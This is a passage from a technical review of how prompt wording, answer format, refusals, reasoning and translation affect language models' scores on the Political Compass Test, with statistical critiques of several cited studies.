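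Kamal and colleagues take the change in scores after fine-tuning as a reason to doubt the test's validity, and it's hard to see why training on summaries of scientific papers should change a model's view of taxation. But fine-tuning, unlike rewording, changes the model rather than the questionnaire. The scores could have moved because training indirectly altered the model's political answers or because it altered habits such as agreeing or picking early options, and average coordinates can't distinguish the two. The effect of the opening also depended on whether the model had been fine-tuned, clearly so in Gemma and Mistral, which is further evidence that wording doesn't affect all models equally.

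The paper overstates the contrast with people by saying that their answers don't change when the framing does. Röttger and colleagues cite survey research going back to the 1970s in which question wording affected human answers, though they judge the instability in language models to be much more extreme.

### Labels at the ends of a scale

A scale that shows only numbers leaves the respondent to guess what the ends mean. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (November 2026) shows how much this can matter. In the study, 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. A language model made the same choices in the role of each person, given only their age, sex and position on a numerical left-right scale.

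In a follow-up with Qwen3-32B, the researchers added one line to the prompt explaining that the lowest number meant extreme left and the highest extreme right. This changed 28.1 percent of the choices in Chile, 20.5 percent in France and 22.4 percent in Brazil.

To see whether the changes made political sense, the researchers estimated how much more popular each proposal was on the left than on the right. They did this separately for real and simulated respondents, then correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the left-right differences followed the same pattern across proposals in both groups.

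| Country and order of proposals | Numbers only | With end labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, original | -0.44 | 0.41 |
| Chile, reversed | -0.47 | 0.39 |
| France, original | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| France, reversed | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Brazil, original | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Brazil, reversed | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The correlation rose in all six comparisons. In Chile it had been negative, so proposals that appealed more to the real right tended to appeal more to the simulated left. The model may have read the numbers partly backwards, though the researchers don't regard this as proven. Checking only for consistency would have missed the problem, because the model used the numbers consistently. From the unlabelled Chilean choices, a classifier could tell which side the prompt had assigned to a simulated person in 92.5 percent of cases.

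In factor-analytic terms, this resembles a loading with the wrong sign, which is more serious than a shifted threshold. The labels raised agreement with the individual people by only three to four percentage points, and the gap between the simulated left and right was still larger than the real one, about 2.7 times as large in Chile.

The experiment covers one model at temperature zero, and the researchers designed it after seeing the first results. The labels described the persona the model was imitating, so the answers do not show the model's own profile. Since the PCT labels all four of its options, the finding applies most directly to studies that describe a persona's politics with an unlabelled number.

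### The same shift from different items

A new opening could move a model's economic score 1.11 points to the left in at least two ways that produce the same coordinates. The model might move 5.6 percent of its probability from the outer right-wing option to the outer left-wing option on each of the 18 economic items, or it might reverse its answer to a single item and leave the other 17 unchanged.

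The remedies differ, however. If a single item is responsible, the researcher can drop it, reword it or let its parameters vary between the two openings, as in a partial invariance model. If all the items moved together, there is no faulty item to remove. Comparing models under one opening would still be safe if the opening moved every model equally, but the results for Mistral and GPT-3.5 contradict that assumption. Item response models such as Wachter and colleagues' give each item its own difficulty, so they could represent a change in a single item that the PCT's fixed weights conceal. With open models, a researcher can also compare the log odds of agreement for each item. This can detect shifts even in items that are not closely balanced, whose answers don't flip at a temperature of zero.

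Wording experiments have an advantage over comparisons between languages, because the researcher can assume that a model has the same political position under two openings that mean the same thing. This assumption serves as an anchor, so even a shift that affects every item equally counts as measurement error rather than a change in the model's politics.

Whether the assumption is sound depends on what it means for a model to have a position. Röttger and colleagues discuss the view that language models are role-players that can produce many characters, and suggest that the models they tested fall somewhere between this and a single stable persona. If "perceives" evokes a different character from "perspective", the position changes with the wording. Averaging over 300 prompts, as Debevc and colleagues do, gives a usable answer on either view, but that answer describes only the model's average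 behaviour over those prompts.

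## Refusals, forced choice and free-text answers

Debevc and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each model, and none gave it a way to decline. In their main procedure, they take the probabilities that a model assigns to the four answer keys as its next token (a word or part of a word), ignore all other tokens and rescale the four probabilities to add up to 100 percent. Suppose that a model would begin with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" 95 percent of the time and gives 0.5 percent each to "strongly disagree" and "disagree", 1 percent to "agree" and 3 percent to "strongly agree". Rescaling raises "strongly agree" from 3 to 60 percent, so the model's coordinates describe answers that it would hardly ever give.

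When a voter skips a survey question, the researcher can count the missing answer. Forcing a language model to choose hides that gap by filling it with an answer from a different process, whatever the model produces when its usual response is unavailable. Forced and unforced administration are therefore two conditions in the sense of Meredith's definition. A forced answer can replace the missing one only if the model's position leads to an answer in the same way under both conditions.

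### What models do when they can decline

Of the 12 earlier PCT studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. Some presented this as a way to reveal a model's true views. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, wrote that their prompt gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models all 62 items with the usual four options but left out the instruction to pick one. An answer counted as valid if it chose a single option. Two versions of Mistral 7B gave valid answers to 75.8 and 71.0 percent of the items, and Llama 2 13B to 45.2 percent. The newer version of GPT-3.5 gave one valid answer, while the older version, both versions of GPT-4 and Zephyr gave none.

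Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers, ten from each model, and found that only 6 percent were refusals to answer. Although 95 percent included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 percent also gave arguments for both sides and 22 percent gave arguments for one side.

Röttger and colleagues doubt that a neutral option would accommodate such answers, because the answers were too varied for even a longer list of options to capture. Wachter and colleagues cite research on human respondents, who use a middle option to express moderate agreement, indecision or reluctance to reveal their view. A middle option would therefore group neutral answers with refusals to answer.

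The researchers next tried four increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the questioner would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One version of Mistral complied fully with all four, and GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6 percent valid answers. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats appeared, while GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers whatever the instruction. Using the same forcing prompt for every model therefore doesn't put them in the same condition. The prompt may barely change the responses of a model that would have answered anyway, but replace nearly every response of another.

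How a study handles the remaining unanswered questions also affects the score. According to the review, Rozado repeated each prompt up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked an option at random if it never did. If a model gives a valid answer 5 percent of the time, all ten attempts fail in 60 percent of cases. Random answers average to the origin, so the model's expected coordinates shrink to 40 percent of what its valid answers imply. It would look more moderate than a model with the same politics that gave valid answers more often.

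### Choosing an option and writing an opinion

To compare multiple-choice with free-text answers, Röttger and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the models from their paraphrase experiment. They removed the four answer options and asked for an opinion in ten everyday settings, such as a debate, a telephone survey, a newspaper commentary and a personal blog. They still instructed the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing.

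GPT-4 then sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". On a sample of 200 texts, its labels matched human labels for 99 percent of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's, so sorting errors can't have affected the results much.

On 19 of the 62 items, GPT-3.5 agreed under most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed under most free-text prompts. Mistral did the same on 23 items. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any item.

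Röttger and colleagues also report the political direction of these changes. They give percentages, and the counts in the table below match them exactly and add up to 19 and 23. The last column shows what to expect if free text only made a model agree less, whatever the item said. This expectation depends on which political direction agreement with each item counts towards, and the items are balanced in this respect on the economic axis but lopsided on the social one.

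| Changes from agreement to disagreement | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Expected from less agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic items, towards the right | 4 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 50% |
| Social items, towards libertarian | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 72% |

The researchers conclude that both models generally give more right-leaning and libertarian responses in free text. But nearly the same pattern would appear if the models simply agreed with statements less often. In that case, about nine of each model's 13 changes would be libertarian, and the actual counts were 11 and nine. On the economic items, 11 of the 16 changes went to the right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 11 or more would go to the right about one time in ten.

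If the models had really moved to the right, they should also have started agreeing with some right-wing propositions. Nine of the 18 economic items are right-wing propositions, including "The rich are too highly taxed", and neither model switched to agreement on any of them. A change in politics is therefore a poor explanation.

The effect on the coordinates could still be large. GPT-3.5's answers changed in the libertarian direction on 11 items and in the authoritarian direction on two, a net change of nine items. Social items span 0.47 points on average, so this could lower the model's social score by up to 4.2 points, more than any shift in the paraphrase experiment.

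### Acquiescence, or a habit of objecting?

The obvious explanation for why every change went in the same direction is acquiescence. On this reading, the model agrees too readily when it only has to pick a multiple-choice label, and does so less when it has to write out an argument.

However, comparing two formats can only show that the model agrees more in one than in the other. A habit of objecting in free text would produce the same changes, and the models show signs of one. In the sample of 200 texts, 79 percent disagreed with the proposition and 16 percent agreed. A perfectly consistent left-libertarian would disagree with nine economic and 31 social items, or 66 percent of the 61 items that count. The models disagreed more often than that, although many published profiles place them well short of the left-libertarian corner.

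If the sample is representative, the models disagreed with about 49 of the 62 items (79 percent) in free text. About 21 of these were changes from agreement, which leaves 28 items, or 45 percent, on which the models already disagreed in multiple choice. Many answers could therefore have changed from disagreement to agreement. A moderate left-libertarian would disagree with between 50 and 66 percent of the items, so the multiple-choice figure looks slightly too low and the free-text figure clearly too high. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that free text is itself a distorted standard for judging multiple choice.

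Some of the extra disagreement may not be bias. Many PCT propositions are sweeping, and someone who has to defend a position in a newspaper may reject an overstatement that they would loosely agree with on a form. For example, a writer could sympathize with the claim that land shouldn't be a commodity and still object to banning its sale. Human respondents might do this too. But then the two formats amount to somewhat different questions, with different thresholds for agreeing with the same item.

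The order of the options is another possible cause. Röttger and colleagues always listed the "disagree" options first, so a preference for later options would have looked like acquiescence. The multiple-choice prompt also included the threat about losing a job, which the free-text prompt lacked, and pressure to comply might encourage agreement. Acquiescence should have made GPT-3.5 look more libertarian on Hartmann and colleagues' negated PCT, but its score was more centrist. This is some evidence against acquiescence, though that test used a different prompt and the result has the other explanations already mentioned.

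Researchers could settle the matter by giving a model pairs of statements with opposite meanings and having it respond to both statements in each pair, both by picking a label and in free text, with the option order reversed half the time. An acquiescent model would tend to agree with both statements when it picks a label, while a model that tends to object would reject both when it writes. Faulborn and colleagues' politically opposite statements would be a good starting point, but researchers would first need to remove the pairs in which a respondent can reject both statements without contradiction.

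### Separating declining from political lean

A prompt can still push a model to take a position when it answers in free text. When instructed to take a clear stance, GPT-3.5 expressed neither agreement nor disagreement in only 8.7 percent of its free-text answers. Wachter and colleagues left out that instruction and asked to what degree the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55 percent of the time. The studies used different statements, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the instruction, but the statements are unlikely to explain most of it.

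Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues and gave each one 105 times to six models. These were the original GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, plus four versions of them that the researchers had fine-tuned on a few dozen examples to express liberal or conservative views. During the test, the fine-tuned versions also received a standing instruction to reflect those views. Another language model, Mistral Small, sorted the free-text answers into four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer".

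The researchers then fitted two item response models in turn. The first covers only whether the language model declined to answer. It is the two-parameter model from the discussion of DIF, but θ now stands for the respondent's tendency to decline, so only the most evasive respondents decline an item with a high location.

The second model uses only the answers that took a position. Here θ stands for political lean, with higher values further right, and the researchers recoded the left-leaning items so that all items point the same way. In the standard version of this model, the generalized partial credit model, each pair of neighbouring options has its own location:

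P(higher option, given one of the two) = exp(a(θ - b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ - b)))

(For both models, the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would leave the probability undefined at θ = b.)

For instance, an item might have a discrimination of 1 and locations of -1, 0 and 1 for the three steps between its four options. For a respondent at 1, the second option is 7.4 times as likely as the first, the third is 2.7 times as likely as the second, and the fourth is as likely as the third. The chances of the four options are therefore about 2, 15, 41 and 41 percent. Because each step has its own location, the distance between "disagree" and "agree" can differ from the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree".

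Separating the two stages improves on forced choice because a model that never answers no longer gets the same score as one that answers evenly. Avoidance rates also varied greatly between versions of the same model.

| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues conclude from these rates that some off-the-shelf models, ChatGPT in particular, are far less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed. This is reasonable as a statement about how often a user who asked such a question would have received a partisan answer. But it doesn't show that the answers the model did give were balanced, since a model can decline most questions and still give partisan answers to the rest.

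The answers a model gives may also be a biased selection. Suppose a model, if forced, would give left-wing answers to half of 100 items and right-wing answers to the other half. When it is free to decline, it declines 85 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second. It gives 7.5 left-wing and 2.5 right-wing answers on average, so three quarters of its visible answers are left-wing even though its forced answers are balanced. Selective declining could also make a one-sided model look balanced. The second stage recovers the lean only if, among respondents with the same lean, declining an item is unrelated to the answer they would have given. The data can't confirm this, because nobody observes the missing answers.

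Sorting free-text answers by agreement may also hide some political lean. Röttger and colleagues found that 22 percent of the invalid answers they read argued for one side, usually with a disclaimer about having no opinions. A classifier that measures only agreement could easily label such answers "prefer not to answer". Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping from text to agreement might be biased and needs validation.

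Their second-stage scores are better evidence of political lean than the avoidance rates. They place the original Llama between its liberal and conservative versions, and the researchers call its output balanced overall. But researchers had trained and instructed the other two versions to take sides, so the range between them is wide enough to include a mildly left-wing or right-wing model. There is also little evidence for GPT-3.5, since a run of 105 statements produced only about eight answers that took a position.

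The item parameters also depend on which models were chosen. The discriminations for declining are plotted on a scale that goes up to 30, far above what is usual for human questionnaires. At a discrimination of 30, moving from 0.1 below an item's location to 0.1 above it raises the chance of declining from 5 to 95 percent. A curve this steep is to be expected here, because the 630 "respondents" are repeated runs of six models, two that often decline and four that rarely do. The parameters may describe the difference between these two groups well without describing how other models would respond.

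Wachter and colleagues point out that models of this kind can be used to test for DIF, for example between families of language models. Their appendix reports discriminations and locations for both stages, but no DIF result. The paper therefore doesn't show that any statement works the same way for GPT-3.5 and Llama, let alone in free text and multiple choice. With three models from each family, it would also be hard to tell a difference between the families from a quirk of a single model.

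### Missing answers in newer models

Refusals have become much less common in PCT studies. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, whose models include GPT-5.2, obtained usable answers 99.8 percent of the time. But these answers don't show what the models would have said without an instruction to choose. A model that follows the instruction may still discuss both sides when a user asks for its opinion.

Newer models don't always comply, either. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which examines how models' political responses change when the prompt includes a biography, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of the biography prompts at the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of them even after retries, and its answers were missing more often for conservative-coded personas than for liberal-coded ones. Most of the open models refused less than 1 percent.

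Missing answers can bias a comparison when they are more common for one group than another. If a model answers for nearly all the liberal personas but only some of the conservative ones, dropping the missing answers leaves two groups that are no longer comparable. The remaining conservative personas might be the milder ones, and the study would then understate how far the model adapts to conservatives. Retrying until the model answers doesn't fix this, because retries succeed more often for some prompts than for others.

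Non-response can also depend on the language. Gurgurov and colleagues counted answers that didn't fit any of the options and found almost none from the larger Qwen 3 models in most languages. For Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B, the rate was 0.7 percent in English and 24.8 percent in Persian. The researchers suspect that models have seen less training data in some languages, so these answers may reflect confusion more than caution.

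Each missing economic answer leaves an average of 1.11 points of the economic score undetermined. If the gaps are spread evenly over the questionnaire, Aya's missing answers in Persian could place its score anywhere within a range of 5 points (0.248 × 18 × 1.11). In English the range is 0.14 points. The missing answers are unlikely to be as one-sided as the ends of the range imply, but a claim that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on why the model didn't answer. At a non-response rate of 0.2 percent, the range is only 0.04 points, and the effect of the response format is a far greater concern.

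### Writing or reasoning before choosing

Debevc and colleagues tested that effect in 2026 with the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. In the chat version of their procedure, which they ran only in English, a model first writes an answer to the proposition. The researchers then add a cue such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four keys, so the model classifies its own text. Qwen models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and the researchers ran them with this mode on and off.

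The comparison of chat with direct choice relies on prompts that matched exactly in both experiments, and there were only 12 per model. The table shows how far the scores moved from the direct-choice scores when the models had no persona. Negative numbers mean further left or more libertarian.

| Procedure | Economic change | Social change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat without reasoning | -0.65 | -0.72 |
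| Chat with reasoning | -1.91 | -1.54 |

The uncertainty intervals for chat without reasoning include zero, so that difference may be noise. The changes with reasoning are larger, and the economic one equals the effect of reversing the answers to nearly two average items. But 12 prompts are too few to estimate the size of these changes precisely.

These results only partly resemble those of the earlier free-text experiment. In both, the social score moved in the libertarian direction, as it would if models agreed less when writing their answers. But on the economic axis, GPT-3.5 and Mistral tended to move right, while the newer models moved left. Acquiescence can't explain an economic shift of -1.91, because agreeing less with all 18 items would barely change the score on a balanced axis.

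Reasoning may also shift scores by making a model attend more to content. A model that answers partly by option position or key has coordinates too close to the origin, as the discussion of scoring showed. If reasoning makes such answers rarer, a left-libertarian model will score as more left and more libertarian even though its latent position hasn't changed. In factor-analytic terms, the loadings would be larger with reasoning than without it, and metric invariance would fail.

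A larger comparison within the Qwen family gives this idea some support. Debevc and colleagues matched chat runs with and without reasoning for four model sizes and six conditions (no persona, a centrist persona and one persona for each of the four quadrants). Reasoning changed the economic score by an average of -0.33 points (interval -0.56 to -0.18). The average social change was -0.20, with an interval that included zero, and Qwen 3 8B moved in the opposite direction from the other three sizes. If reasoning pushes every persona further in its own direction, the left-wing and right-wing shifts will largely cancel out in the average. The small average could also mean that the 12-prompt comparison exaggerated the effect.

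Scores also varied less from prompt to prompt with reasoning, with a standard deviation typically 44 percent smaller on the social axis and 15 percent smaller on the economic one. Since the average moved too, the researchers warn against treating the reasoning scores as a more precise measurement of the same position. The two modes also used different temperatures and limits on text length, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

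The chat procedure still forces a choice at the end. When both the text and the final key gave a clear position, the two matched in 95.0 percent of answers, but in only 75.3 percent for Gemma 3 1B. This check leaves out texts without a clear stance, where the final key adds the most to what the model wrote.

Separate results for each persona would help distinguish the explanations for the economic shift. Right-wing personas should move further right if reasoning increases the loadings, but move left like the other personas if reasoning shifts the models' politics to the left or makes left-wing options easier to pick.

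## Languages and translations

When a model's answers change between languages, the change is harder to interpret than one caused by rewording within a single language, because the model may really hold different positions in, say, English and French. The most detailed attempt to separate the effects of language and translation is the October 2026 experiment by Levy Yeyati and colleagues.

### Five models in three languages

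The researchers gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the PCT to three generations of OpenAI models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The models had no persona and answered each statement with a single digit. Each model took the test four times in each language at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers compared each item only with its own translation in the same model, so a missing answer in one language also removed the matching answer in the other.

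| Model | English (economic, social) | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | (-5.65, -3.87) | (-3.53, -3.23) | (-0.87, 0.31) |
| GPT-4o | (-5.68, -5.28) | (-5.75, -6.74) | (-6.62, -7.69) |
| GPT-5.2 | (-5.71, -6.09) | (-5.81, -6.67) | (-7.43, -6.92) |
| Qwen-2.5 | (-6.28, -6.03) | (-6.28, -6.44) | (-5.96, -6.65) |
| Mistral Large | (-4.87, -5.35) | (-6.59, -6.55) | (-6.18, -7.39) |

Fourteen of the 15 positions are in the left-libertarian quadrant, but the models move by very different amounts and in different directions when the language changes. From English to French, GPT-3.5 moves 4.78 points to the right on the economic axis, equivalent to reversing the answers to more than four average items. GPT-5.2 moves 1.72 points to the left, and Qwen-2.5 hardly moves. No single correction for French could therefore make all the models' scores comparable with their English ones.

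To see whether a few items were responsible for the shifts, the researchers resampled each axis's items with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the shift each time. The resulting interval shows how much a shift depends on which items the test includes. For GPT-3.5's economic shift in French, it runs from 1.94 to 7.94, so the move to the right does not come from one or two statements. Of the 30 shifts between pairs of languages, 13 had a 90 percent interval that excluded zero. Those whose 95 percent interval also excluded zero were more than twice their standard deviation across the four runs.

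GPT-4o's economic score moved only 0.94 points to the left in French, but the interval runs from -3.69 to 2.13. An interval this wide around a modest shift means that some answers moved a long way left while others moved right. Most of this change cancels out in the total, so a researcher who looked only at coordinates would underestimate how differently the French items work.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that the correlation between economic and social scores rises from 0.23 in English to 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French. The French figure may be due to one outlier, GPT-3.5, which lies far from the other models on both axes. Among the other four models' average French positions, the correlation is only about 0.05. The higher correlations therefore don't establish that the two axes merge outside English, which would be a failure of configural invariance. The study did not fit a latent-variable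 model, and five language models would be far too few for one.

### Rankings that change with the language

Five models form ten pairs. Switching from English to Spanish reverses which model scores higher in four pairs on the economic axis and four on the social axis. Switching from English to French reverses four on the economic axis and five on the social axis. The researchers caution that some models have nearly identical scores, so their order could change from one run to the next.

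This caution matters less on the economic axis than one might expect. The three OpenAI models are effectively tied in English, with economic scores within 0.07 points of one another, but they happen to keep the same order in all three languages. In Spanish, the economic reversal rate is 40 percent, and all four reversals come from Mistral Large, which moves from furthest right of the five models in English to furthest left in Spanish. The other four keep their English order.

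On the social axis, the Spanish reversals are less secure because all the models except GPT-3.5 lie within 0.31 points of one another in Spanish. Based on the variation between runs, the standard error of the difference between the two models furthest apart in this group is about 0.23 points, so their order is close to undetermined. The French reversals are more secure. GPT-4o and Mistral Large both moved more than two points in the libertarian direction, and four of the five reversed pairs were at least 0.46 points apart in both languages.

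### A second translation and a second wording

A shift between the official versions could come from translation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues audited the official Spanish version before looking at any answers and flagged ten items whose meaning had changed. These items make up 16 percent of the questionnaire and accounted for 17 percent of the total movement on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social axis, so they contributed little more than their share.

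The researchers also used DeepL, a machine translation system, to produce new Spanish and French versions from the English original. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 items differently from the official one. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. Across the five models, the economic shifts from English to Spanish correlated at 0.94 between the two translations. Without GPT-3.5, which had a large shift, the correlation falls to about 0.79.

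Two translations into the same language also provide a baseline that a comparison between languages lacks. If both are faithful, a model should get the same score on both, so any difference is measurement error. The table shows the average absolute change for the four models other than GPT-3.5.

| Change in the questionnaire | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| English to official Spanish | 0.47 | 0.91 |
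| Official Spanish to machine Spanish | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| English to official French | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| Official French to machine French | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Replacing one Spanish translation with another changed these models' economic scores about as much as switching from English to Spanish. Some of this change is random variation between runs, but the small economic shifts in Spanish still cannot support any conclusion about politics. The social shifts look much more reliable, since in both languages they are about five times as large as the effect of a new translation.

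In a third experiment, the researchers changed the wording within each language by translating every version into German and back. This altered 53 English, 57 Spanish and 59 French items. With the new English wording, four models scored between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right on the economic axis. These shifts were larger than most of those between languages, even though the intended meaning was the same.

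This change in the English scores probably explains why the comparison with Spanish also changed. With the official questionnaires, only Mistral Large was clearly further left in Spanish than in English, but with the reworded ones, four of the five models were. The Spanish-English difference moved left by 0.9 to 2.2 points in every model except Mistral Large, about as much as the English scores had moved right. The new English wording may therefore have created most of the apparent shift in Spanish. A comparison between two languages depends on the wording of both questionnaires, including the English original.

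Several French shifts persisted through all these changes. GPT-5.2's economic score was 1.72 points further left in French with the official wording, 1.63 with the machine translation and 3.06 after rewording. GPT-4o's social score was 2.41, 2.00 and 2.42 points more libertarian in the same three conditions.

### More disagreement in Spanish

A shift that remains after retranslation could still come from a model's tendency to agree less in one language. On the PCT, agreeing less lowers the social score but barely changes the balanced economic score. GPT-4o's Spanish scores fit that pattern, with a social shift of -1.46 and an economic shift of -0.06.

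An earlier version of the study, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, April 2026), makes it possible to check this. It tested the same five models at temperature zero under a neutral persona and five personas from Argentine politics, and it lists how much each item contributed to the average Spanish-English shift. Adding these contributions separately for the two kinds of social item gives the following totals.

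| Model | 31 items where agreement is authoritarian | 12 items where agreement is libertarian | Total social shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | -0.09 | -0.09 |
| GPT-4o | -0.56 | +0.23 | -0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | -0.52 | -0.06 | -0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5 | -0.10 | +0.48 | +0.38 |
| Mistral Large | +0.08 | -0.15 | -0.07 |

A model that became more libertarian in Spanish should have negative numbers in both columns, while one that only agreed less should have a negative number for authoritarian statements and a positive one for libertarian statements. GPT-4o closely fits the second pattern, with an average contribution per item of -0.018 for authoritarian statements and +0.019 for libertarian ones. It rejected both kinds more often, by nearly the same amount, and its score shifted in the libertarian direction because the PCT has more authoritarian statements than libertarian ones.

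Qwen-2.5 also agreed less with both kinds of statement, but mainly with the libertarian ones, so its score moved in the authoritarian direction. GPT-5.2's shift looks more political, since both its numbers are negative, though the second is small. These averages over six personas don't establish what caused the October shifts, but they show that two models can both agree less in Spanish while their social scores move in opposite directions.

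The language effect also depended heavily on the persona. Mistral Large's economic score moved 1.75 points to the left in Spanish under the neutral persona, almost the same as in October, but 0.13 points to the right when averaged over all six personas. A language effect measured without a persona may therefore disappear once the prompt assigns one.

Both versions of the study also used the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, whose items the researchers sorted into two axes and scored with their own weights. In the April data, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-2.5 were further right in Spanish on the PCT but further left on the IDRlabs test, and all four intervals excluded zero. In the October data, GPT-3.5 again showed no rightward shift on the IDRlabs test, and GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large were further left on it in Spanish. If these models held different economic views in Spanish, they should shift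 in the same direction on both tests of economic position. The conflicting results suggest that the shifts depend heavily on the particular statements.

### Why other studies find larger or smaller effects

Debevc and colleagues report more stable results across their 14 languages, with the personas usually keeping their relative positions. They conclude that the models apply broadly the same political representation in every language, and that translation and word choice add some drift.

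Their numbers are closer to those of Levy Yeyati and colleagues than the two descriptions suggest. Their language effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points. If these effects follow a normal distribution, two languages picked at random will differ by about 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. The average Spanish-English shift in the October study was 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis. The French shifts were larger, about 1.8 and 2.0 points, partly because of GPT-3.5.

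The studies disagree about order mainly because they rank different things. A Marxist persona and a laissez-faire persona can be 14 points apart, so a drift of less than a point won't reverse their order. The five models without a persona were on average only 0.58 points apart on the economic axis in English, so the same drift can easily reorder them.

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, tested 15 models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, sometimes assigning the model a nationality. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues' review, changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality did. But the questionnaires were machine translations, so the measured effect of language includes the effect of any translation errors.

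Helwe and colleagues found smaller models more stable, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues found that scores mostly varied less across languages in larger versions of a model. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse fell in several quadrants depending on the language, while the 32-billion version's results for nearly all languages formed a tight left-libertarian cluster. The findings may disagree because a small model can look stable when it barely responds to the statements, as Gemma 3 1B did.

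The review adds that larger models in Gurgurov and colleagues' study had more pairs of languages with significantly different positions. This is compatible with a tighter cluster, because if a large model's answers vary less from one prompt to another, a half-point difference between two languages may be statistically significant when a small model's two-point difference is not. The number of significant differences therefore doesn't measure how far scores move between languages.

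GPT-3.5's unusual French shift also appears in an older, independent experiment, but its Spanish shift goes in the opposite direction. Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, entered the 14 official PCT versions into the web interfaces of ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. ChatGPT scored (-4.13, -5.49) in English and (-2.25, -2.31) in French, so it again moved right and towards authoritarianism, though less far. In Spanish it moved 1.75 points left, whereas GPT-3.5 moved 2.13 points right in the October study.

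Most of these comparisons cover widely spoken or European languages. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports more variable PCT results in five Pakistani languages than in English. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 30 languages, including Sindhi, Balochi and Amharic. Debevc and colleagues found no simple divide between languages with a lot of training data and those with little, since scores shifted about as much in Slovenian and Persian as in French and German. But they tested only 14 languages, which is too few to rule out larger effects in languages like Sindhi.

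### Few differences in voting advice statements

The clearest contrary result comes from *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025). The researchers tested 15 models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They kept the six models that passed at least half of a series of robustness tests, such as giving consistent answers to reworded prompts. They found no significant overall difference between English and any other language. Differences on individual issues were rare, though models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

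GPT-3.5 was among the six models, so the choice of model can't fully explain the contrast with the PCT results. Weeber and colleagues averaged over several prompt wordings and many more statements, which lets shifts in opposite directions cancel out. They also reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, so a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" didn't count. They removed models that were sensitive to wording, which probably also removed some that were sensitive to translation.

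Their test may also have missed small effects. For individual issues they used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the answers in the five languages as separate samples. Because the statements were the same in every language, a paired test was possible, and it could have detected a small shift that recurred across statements. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't establish that the scores are equivalent, and it is weaker evidence of equivalence than the same result from a paired test would be.

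Weeber and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing invariance. They trained two small models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers to statements from English-language party manifestos. The preferred answer was to agree half the time and disagree the other half, so the models couldn't succeed by learning to agree. Although the training data was entirely in English, the models' answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. The main exception was the Llama model trained to prefer right-wing answers, whose answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages.

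This is roughly what equal loadings would produce. It doesn't show whether the thresholds are equal, because a French item could be harder to agree with both before and after the training.

### Language in free text

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages instead of answering questionnaires. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A classifier trained on the passages for and against then placed the responses to the neutral request between those two sets.

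Language, including its interaction with topic, accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variance in this neutral point, and the choice of model for 12 percent. These shares exclude differences between passages on the same topic in the same language, which accounted for 88 percent of the total variance. Language accounted for about 7 percent of the total.

Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. A language that moved the neutral passages towards one side on democracy might move them the other way on gender, so there was hardly any general lean to correct for. This helps explain why a large and varied set of statements can show only a small overall difference between languages even when individual topics shift. The PCT's economic axis has only 18 items, so such shifts are less likely to cancel out.

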